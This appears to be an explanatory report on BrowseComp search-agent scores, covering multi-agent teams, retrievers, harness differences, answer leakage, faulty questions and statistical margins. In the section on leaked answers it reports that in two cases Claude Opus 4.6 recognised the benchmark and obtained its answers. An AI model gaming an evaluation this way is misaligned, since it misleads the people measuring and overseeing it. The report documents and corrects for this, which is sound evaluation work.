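Argus beat majority voting by 15 to 19 points. For two of the three models, voting scored below a single attempt, as in the invented case. The comparison favours Argus somewhat, because the Navigator can send out more Searchers after the first eight. Better use of evidence still seems to matter, because accuracy fell from 74.5% to 69.3% when the Navigator received the same findings as plain text instead of a graph.

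Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose from 55.0% with 0.4 million Searcher tokens per question to 86.2% with 25.6 million, 64 times as many. The increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of the token count, so each doubling added a similar number of points, about 5.2 on average.

Part of this rise comes from the Navigator. One Searcher working alone scored 55.0%, and adding the Navigator to a single initial Searcher raised the score to 62.2%. The researchers saw no flattening at the largest budget, but at 5.2 points per doubling, accuracy would reach 100% in fewer than three more doublings, so the gains must shrink soon.

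Stronger models gained less from using multiple agents. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, an orchestrator without search tools divided the task among subagents, each with a 200,000-token context. This setup scored 86.6%, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent. Moonshot AI went further by using reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to direct its own subagents.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in teams of five or ten agents. Each agent received the full question and the same tools, and could message the others while searching. One agent led the team and was responsible for the final answer. The team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent, which means it made about a third fewer errors.

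Speed improved more. The team of five was 5.6 times faster than a single agent with a 10-million-token budget, and the team of ten was 5.9 times faster. Each team member could use at most 1 million tokens, which shortened the longest searches. This may explain why doubling the team saved so little extra time. Anthropic calculated these speeds from token counts, fixed processing rates and the time spent on tools, so they don't account for delays from busy servers.

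Costs rose with the number of agents, so a team is most attractive to someone who needs an answer quickly and can pay more for it. Anthropic ran both the single agents and the teams on a pre-release configuration of Opus 5, and advises comparing the setups with each other rather than treating the results as absolute scores.

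## How far can the reported scores be compared and trusted?

Anthropic advises comparing its setups only with each other, and similar caution applies to other developers' scores because developers usually test their own models with their own software. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used web search, a tool for fetching pages, code execution and context compaction, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. Another laboratory may use a different search engine, token limit or grader, and block different sites.

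Scores from different harnesses often appear side by side. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra seems to mix results from two. It lists 90.8% for Opus 5, the same figure that Anthropic published, so OpenAI probably copied it instead of running the test itself. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API.

One leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, which is 1.8 points (about 23 questions) above OpenAI's 90.4%. The source of the higher figure is unclear. A higher effort setting in the same test can't explain the gap, because OpenAI already reports the best result at any effort setting. A Pro version, a team of agents or a different search tool could explain it. The name also covers two slightly different models, one in ChatGPT's ordinary chat and one in OpenAI's table. OpenAI's 90.4% is the safer figure to use because the company explains how it chose that figure.

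The grader probably matters less. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 answers that GPT-5.4-mini had graded in their tests of search agents, and disagreed with one grade. Short answers leave little room for judgement. Grading is much less consistent for long research reports. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a benchmark of such reports, the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points.

### Different scores for the same models

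In *LightThinker++* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to manage their memory, researchers list BrowseComp scores that differ widely from the developers' own:

| Model | Developer's score | Score in *LightThinker++* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 61.5% | +6.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.0% | 23.6% | −6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 35.0% | −16.4 points |

By the developers' figures, GPT-5 leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by 3.5 points. In *LightThinker++*, it leads by 26.5.

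The researchers' search tool returned ten Google results per query. A second tool opened pages and used another model, Qwen-Flash, to extract the relevant evidence, so an agent could miss a clue that Qwen-Flash left out. But this setup can't simply be harder than the developers' own, because GPT-5 scored higher with it.

The models may not have run in the same mode either. DeepSeek's 51.4% is for V3.2 in thinking mode, but the table in *LightThinker++* gives only the model's name. That paper used V3.2 with thinking turned off to write training examples for its own agent. If it also tested V3.2 that way, the difference in mode could explain much of the 16-point gap.

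Some of the figures may also come from other publications. The table gives 14.1% for the original Kimi K2, the same score Alibaba's researchers listed in 2025. For these reasons, the table is weak evidence that either developer misreported its score, but it does show that a model's name alone isn't enough to identify a result.

### Separating the model from the search engine

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes one major difference between setups by providing a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the 1,266 questions.

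The researchers first gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed to provide evidence for 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers couldn't download at least one of the pages it cited. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passages that supported each clue and searched for at least 20 minutes when something was missing. Of these questions, 830 passed. To make the search harder, the researchers added about 76 pages per question that looked relevant but weren't part of the evidence.

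Every model then used the same search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The researchers changed only the retriever, the component that chooses documents for a query. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can connect a query about Danish members of parliament with a page about someone's election to the Folketing, even if the page never uses the word "parliament".

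| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 points |

With the better retriever instead of BM25, GPT-5 gained 14.2 points while making slightly fewer searches per question (21.7 instead of 23.2). Across its searches, it retrieved 79% of the evidence documents, compared with 62% using BM25.

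The retriever also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 but lost to it by 8.1 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce on 830 questions. On the live web, a model could rank above another partly because its developer has a better search engine. The effect is probably smaller for late-2026 systems because they have only about ten points left to gain.

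Scores also depend on how much of a document the agent can read. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. When they gave it all the evidence directly, without a search, it scored 93.5%. Most of its failures in the ordinary test therefore came from not finding the right documents rather than misreading them.

BrowseComp-Plus scores can't be used in place of BrowseComp scores. The BrowseComp-Plus collection is tiny compared with the web, and the selection favours questions for which o3 or a student could find evidence. Some of the 436 BrowseComp questions left out may be unusually hard, and others may be faulty. BrowseComp-Plus is most useful for comparing models under equal conditions or testing one change at a time.

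A fixed collection also stays the same over time, unlike the web. Sites close and pages change, so a clue that an agent could check in April 2025 may be gone by late 2026. New pages may make some questions easier. Two scores from different years would therefore come from somewhat different tests, even with an identical harness.

### Leaked answers

Some of those new pages contain the answers. Papers that use BrowseComp sometimes print a question and its answer as an example, and an agent searching for the question's clues may find both. This is a form of contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's answers reach a model through its training data or through pages it finds during the test.

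Anthropic corrected two scores for this reason. In February 2026, it reported 83.97% for Claude Opus 4.6 as a single agent and 86.81% for a group of agents. A month later, an improved detection system flagged 3 single-agent answers that the original system had missed, and 11 answers from the group.

Anthropic marked the 3 single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the single-agent score to 83.73%. It reran the other 11 questions with the leaks blocked, and the agents solved 8 of them, so the multi-agent score fell only to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. The reruns suggest that agents often find leaked answers to questions they could have solved anyway. If so, the single-agent correction may be slightly too harsh.

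*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that most of the leaks came from public papers and blog posts, but that in two cases the model recognised the benchmark and obtained its answers.

The corrections are small, at three questions each, but the original detection system missed some cases and the improved one may have missed others. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so its results for smaller token budgets may still include leaked answers.

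For Opus 5, Anthropic blocked a list of web addresses and any page or search result containing the benchmark's name. This filter would miss a page that copied a question without mentioning the benchmark. It could also block some legitimate evidence, because the list includes all of a large site for sharing models and datasets.

Anthropic then used a Claude model and an automated system to look for leaked answers in the completed runs, and counted every flagged answer as wrong. It describes this second check for the pre-release runs that compared single agents with teams, but not for the standard BrowseComp test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra table has no note about blocked sites or leaked answers for its BrowseComp scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two companies checked their scores equally strictly.

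Even if pages are blocked during a test, a model can still use answers it learned in training. Opus 4.6's training data included web pages from as late as May 2025, a month after OpenAI published BrowseComp, and Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026. Testing a model without browsing can indicate roughly how much it already knows. MiniMax M2.5, for example, had a pass@4 of 44.5% without tools, so it probably already knew a good deal.

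A model that scores high without tools may have worked out the answers from facts it learned from ordinary web pages in training, as o1 presumably did when the benchmark was new. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised the benchmark.

A better test for leaked answers would add new, unpublished questions about equally old facts. If a model without tools solved 40% of BrowseComp and 15% of the new questions, leaked answers would be a likely explanation. Questions about recent events wouldn't work, because a model could fail them for lack of recent knowledge. Anthropic reports scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but describes only a BrowseComp test with tools for Opus 5.

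### Faulty questions and answers

A model can also lose credit for a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues found 10 faulty questions in a sample of 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. They flagged possible errors with FineVerify, their answer-checking method, and confirmed them by hand.

The researchers looked for two kinds of fault in the benchmark. In the first, a model gave the reference answer, but FineVerify found no evidence for one of the question's requirements. In one such case, the question's writer had apparently confused two people with the same name. In the second, repeated attempts produced several answers that all met every requirement. For instance, one question asked for a player's previous team, although the player had belonged to more than one.

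Ten in 200 is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The true rate may be higher, because this method depends on a model reaching the reference answer or a valid alternative, and could easily miss an error in a question that no attempt solved. Zhao and colleagues also didn't examine the 436 questions that BrowseComp-Plus leaves out. Faults may be more common there, because many of those questions lacked evidence that anyone could confirm.

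Models could score above 95% even with a 5% error rate in the questions. A model can still earn credit on a question with a false clue, as the models did in the cases that exposed those clues. When several answers are valid, it may happen to give the reference answer. But faults matter more as scores rise. If the 5% rate held across BrowseComp, about 63 questions would be faulty, compared with the roughly 108 that GPT-6 Astra failed. Some of those failures could be correct answers that the grader rejected. A later system could gain points by guessing what the trainer had in mind.

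Zhao and colleagues corrected the 10 questions before comparing ways of choosing an answer, so those faults don't affect their main results. They did not revise their second sample.

### Chance

Chance affects every score, even with a perfect harness and perfect questions. If the 1,266 questions are treated as a random sample of the similar questions that trainers could have written, the usual 95% range around a score is:

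score ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error for a score is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 92% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, this is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/1,266), or about ±1.5 percentage points. A one-point lead, which is about 13 questions, is within that margin.

Scores from smaller samples are less precise. Allabadi and colleagues made a set of 120 questions because the full benchmark costs too much for many academic laboratories to run, and several other teams have used samples of 200.

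| Questions | Range around a score of 50% | Range around a score of 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,266 (BrowseComp) | ±2.8 points | ±1.5 points |
| 830 (BrowseComp-Plus) | ±3.4 points | ±1.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±3.8 points |
| 120 | ±8.9 points | ±4.9 points |

These ranges describe how much a score could differ on other questions of the same kind. Scores usually vary less when a test is repeated on the same questions, because a model solves some of them every time and others never. Suppose a model always solves 1,100 questions, never solves 66, and has a 65% chance on each of the remaining 100. It would average 92%, and about 95% of its runs would fall within 0.7 points of that.

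Because of this variation, reporting the best of several runs raises a score slightly. If a developer tested that model at five equally good effort settings, the highest score would be about 0.4 points above the true average. That is more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, although both models benefited from the same rule.

GPT-6 Astra solved about 14 more questions than GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that lead is more than chance depends on how many questions only one of the two models solved. Suppose there were 100 such questions, 57 solved by GPT-6 Astra and 43 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 20, so it could explain a lead of 14. If there were instead 40 such questions, split 27 to 13, chance could produce a difference of only about 12, and the same lead would be just large enough to count as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better.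 A list of the questions each model solved would give the actual counts.
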